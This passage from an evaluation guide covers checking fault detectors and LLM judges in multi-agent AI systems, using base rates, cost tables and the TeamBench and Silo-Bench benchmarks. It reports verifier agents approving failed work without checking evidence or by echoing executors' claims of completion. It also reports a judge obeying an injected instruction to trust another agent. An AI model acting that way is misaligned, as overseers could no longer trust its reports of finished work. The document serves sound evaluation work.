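| Cost | Does almost nothing |

All five belong in one table, with separate columns for faulty and sound handoffs, because abstaining may be the right result when a message is faulty but is always a loss when it is sound. The team should also inspect the messages themselves, since a cautious receiver can produce a good outcome from a faulty message.

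### Why a detector's score needs a baseline

Before BRIDGE can repair a handoff, it has to detect the fault. Su and colleagues tested this step on 562 recorded runs from the MAST dataset. Half of them had a handoff fault. Of the other 281, 224 had a different error, such as a failed tool, so a detector couldn't succeed just by noticing that something had gone wrong.

The paper reports F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of faults that the detector finds. With P for precision and R for recall,

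F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A detector that flags every run has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50% on this test, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 66.7%. With GPT-5.6-Terra, BRIDGE scored 69.8%, the highest of any method. Just asking the model scored 67.5%, less than a point above flagging everything.

These scores are weak evidence that automatic detection works, but they don't show that it fails. F1 doesn't count the sound runs that the detector correctly leaves unflagged, and the paper gives neither precision nor recall, so very different detectors could have produced almost the same score.

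| Detector | Faulty runs flagged | Other runs flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 281 of 281 | 281 of 281 | 50.0% | 100% | 66.7% |
| Flags nearly everything | 281 of 281 | 243 of 281 | 53.6% | 100% | 69.8% |
| Makes both errors equally often | 196 of 281 | 85 of 281 | 69.8% | 69.8% | 69.8% |
| Flags only certain cases | 151 of 281 | 0 of 281 | 100% | 53.7% | 69.9% |

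The detector in the second row would be nearly useless. The one in the last row would miss almost half the faults, but a team could act on every alarm. Across these possibilities, the detector is wrong on about 23% to 43% of the runs. Even 23% is too high for a system that stops or rewrites work without further review.

The test also draws mostly on one system, MetaGPT, which produced 364 of the 562 runs, all with older models. Some of the detectors' apparent mistakes may be errors in o1's labels.

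### How often an alarm is right

In most systems, far fewer than half of handoffs are faulty, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it catches 80% of faulty handoffs (sensitivity is another name for recall). Its specificity is 90%, meaning that it leaves 90% of sound handoffs alone. If 5% of handoffs are faulty, 1,000 handoffs give these results:

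| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms (about 30%) are correct. The detector wrongly flags a small share of sound handoffs, but there are 19 times as many sound handoffs as faulty ones.

On a test set that was half faulty, 89% of the same detector's alarms would be right, and its F1 would be 84%. At a fault rate of 5%, its F1 is 43%. Flagging everything would give an F1 of 66.7% on the half-faulty set and 9.5% at the 5% fault rate, so an F1 score means little without the fault rate.

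Whether a 30% hit rate is good enough depends on what an alarm triggers. Assume a fault leads to a wrong $450 ticket unless an alarm prevents it, and a question to the contractor costs $15, as before. Assume halting the work costs $200, because a person has to investigate and the fare may rise in the meantime.

| Response to an alarm | Cost of alarms | Cost of missed faults | Total per 1,000 bookings |
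|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | $0 | $22,500 | $22,500 |
| Ask the contractor | $2,025 | $4,500 | $6,525 |
| Halt the work | $27,000 | $4,500 | $31,500 |

The detector saves about $16,000 if its alarms trigger questions, but costs $9,000 more than having no detector if they halt the work. Halting saves money only if it costs less than about $133 per alarm. For flexible tickets, where a mistake costs $20, even asking questions would cost more than it saves.

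It is therefore sensible to ask first and halt only if the answer confirms the fault or no answer arrives before an irreversible step. Zhou and colleagues found a similar benefit from fetching fresh evidence only after a failed check. In fault-free runs, this used 13% to 15% fewer web requests than fetching it every time, and the success rate was the same.

### Comparing an LLM judge with people

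If an LLM judge decides whether a run succeeded or a restriction survived, its mistakes affect every number in the test. The team can check the judge against cases from the audit, once the people who labelled them have resolved their disagreements. The sample needs plenty of failures, so the team may have to include more than a random sample would. The judge labels these cases without seeing the human labels. The team can't check the judge on cases it used to improve the judge's prompt.

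A count of each kind of error is the most useful result, because a poor judge can still have high overall accuracy. Cemri and colleagues compared o1's failure labels with experts' labels, first with no examples in the prompt and then with a few.

| | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without examples | 89% | 62% | 68% | 0.58 |
| With examples | 94% | 77% | 83% | 0.77 |

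The judge missed 38% of the failures despite being 89% accurate. Most failure modes are absent from most runs, so "absent" is usually the right answer. The accuracy and kappa imply that the experts marked a failure mode as present in roughly 15% of cases. A judge that always answered "absent" would therefore be about 85% accurate, with a kappa of zero.

Kappa also depends on how common faults are. The detector with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have a kappa of 0.70 if half the handoffs were faulty and 0.39 if 5% were. A team can't compare two judges by kappa if their test sets have very different fault rates.

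A high kappa shows that the judge and the people usually give the same labels, but both can make the same mistake. Kappa also doesn't show which errors remain. A judge could agree with people about dozens of formatting rules and still miss most lost approvals, so the team should report results for restrictions separately.

Kappa doesn't show that the categories measure the right thing, either. In *MAS-FIRE*, GPT-5's labels for how agents responded to faults matched human labels with a kappa of 0.94. But Jia and colleagues also report that one type of defence was activated in 100% of runs with altered role prompts. They counted it as activated because the fault had changed the prompt, so the figure doesn't show that any agent noticed a problem.

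Human labels also need care, because a quick approval by a busy person is a poor standard for judging a model. In *TeamBench*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three-person teams do some of the benchmark's tasks, with one member approving the result. The approvers passed all 11 submissions, but none of the submissions met every requirement in the automatic grading. Some of those failures may come from differences in the test environment.

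### What TeamBench and Silo-Bench test

TeamBench is a benchmark for teams in which no single agent can do the whole job. The Planner reads the full requirements but can't edit the work, the Executor does the work from a short brief and the Planner's messages, and the Verifier decides whether the result is acceptable. The operating system enforces these limits. In 161 of the benchmark's 851 task templates, critical conditions appear only in the full requirements, so these tasks are a fairly close match for cases where one agent must pass a restriction on to another.

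In May 2026, the best of 13 models, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 37.8% of 90 tasks when working as a team of agents and 35.6% when working alone. The benchmark also measures how much information passes between agents. Across 792 runs on 15 tasks, the Planner's messages contained 79% of the critical terms in the requirements, but only 24% appeared in the Executor's tool inputs and outputs. The Executor may have understood some terms without repeating them, so 24% is a minimum for the share that reached it.

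Verifiers approved 49.4% of the submissions that failed automatic grading. The rate ranged from 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 77% for Gemini-3 Flash. Some approved work without looking at the evidence, and others repeated the Executor's claim that it had finished. In a separate test with Gemini-3 Flash in every role, removing the Verifier raised the average partial score by 5.5 points. Kim and colleagues recommend comparing LLM judges with automatic graders or audited results, and reporting how often they disagree.

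A scoring detail can make teamwork appear to help. *Global Coherence* (2026) reanalyses TeamBench runs in which teams passed 35.4% of tasks and single agents with the full requirements passed 15.9%. Many of the single agents had done the work but hadn't written the final sign-off file. Without the sign-off requirement, the rates were 36.0% and 31.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. TeamBench's own leaderboard ignores a missing sign-off.

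*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of 2 to 100 agents on 30 kinds of computing problem, such as finding the largest number when each agent has only part of the list. A program generates the data along with the correct answer, so scoring doesn't need a judge. Across 1,620 runs, the average success rate was 36.9% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 16.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% for Qwen3-Next-80B.

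The benchmark uses a single agent with all the data as a baseline. GPT-OSS-120B solved 80% of the hardest group of tasks as a single agent, and 41% when the data was split between two agents. A common mistake was answering too soon. In one run, an agent submitted its answer after hearing from only 28 of the 100 agents.

Newer models do better on both benchmarks. The two models in the BRIDGE tests completed nearly half of the TeamBench tasks and about two thirds of the Silo-Bench tasks without any repair. Differences in set-up may explain some of the improvement. Neither model is a flagship, so the best models of late 2026 probably score higher.

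Silo-Bench is a good test of whether a check notices missing facts, but its tasks are synthetic and have no user whose intent an agent could misread. TeamBench is more realistic, but some of its findings rest on few tasks. For example, its comparison of different models in each role used 25 tasks and one small model from each of three companies. The rankings of the 27 combinations in repeated runs had a rank correlation of only 0.09 to 0.28, where 1 would mean the same order each time, so they are too unstable to guide a team's choice of models.

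### Resetting thresholds when the model changes

A threshold that suits one model can be wrong for another. Su and colleagues found that their measurements of which repairs help didn't carry over between models. Adding an available fact to the outgoing message passed their utility gate with DeepSeek, but with GPT-5.6-Terra it helped in only 4 of 12 cases, too few to pass overall. The samples are small, but using DeepSeek's setting for GPT-5.6-Terra would have allowed repairs that GPT-5.6-Terra's results didn't support.

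A stronger model can make a check fail more often. In one test, *MAS-FIRE* told Table-Critic's judge to trust another agent's answers without checking them, then put errors in those answers. With DeepSeek-V3, the system still solved 70.6% of the tasks it had solved before, because the judge often ignored the instruction and checked anyway. With GPT-5, which followed the instruction more faithfully, the system still solved only 6.3%.

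Alarms also become less reliable as agents improve. If a new model reduced the share of faulty handoffs from 5% to 1% and the detector stayed the same, only 7.5% of the detector's alarms would be correct. Asking the contractor would still save money on $450 tickets, but halting would be an even worse choice.

Results from a single model need retesting before anyone relies on them. *Aegis* (2025), which injects faults based on MAST's categories, used GPT-4o-mini for every agent. Each team of agents in Silo-Bench also used one model throughout, so the benchmark's results don't cover teams that combine a strong orchestrator with cheaper subagents.

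A team can keep a set of sound and faulty handoffs and rerun its checks on them whenever it changes a model, a prompt or the software around them. It should choose the new alarm threshold on one part of the set and measure the results on another, since a threshold nearly always looks best on the cases used to choose it. The team should add faults from live use to the set as people find them. It also needs to read a random sample of handoffs that raised no alarm, because the faults its checks miss will not appear in the alarm log.
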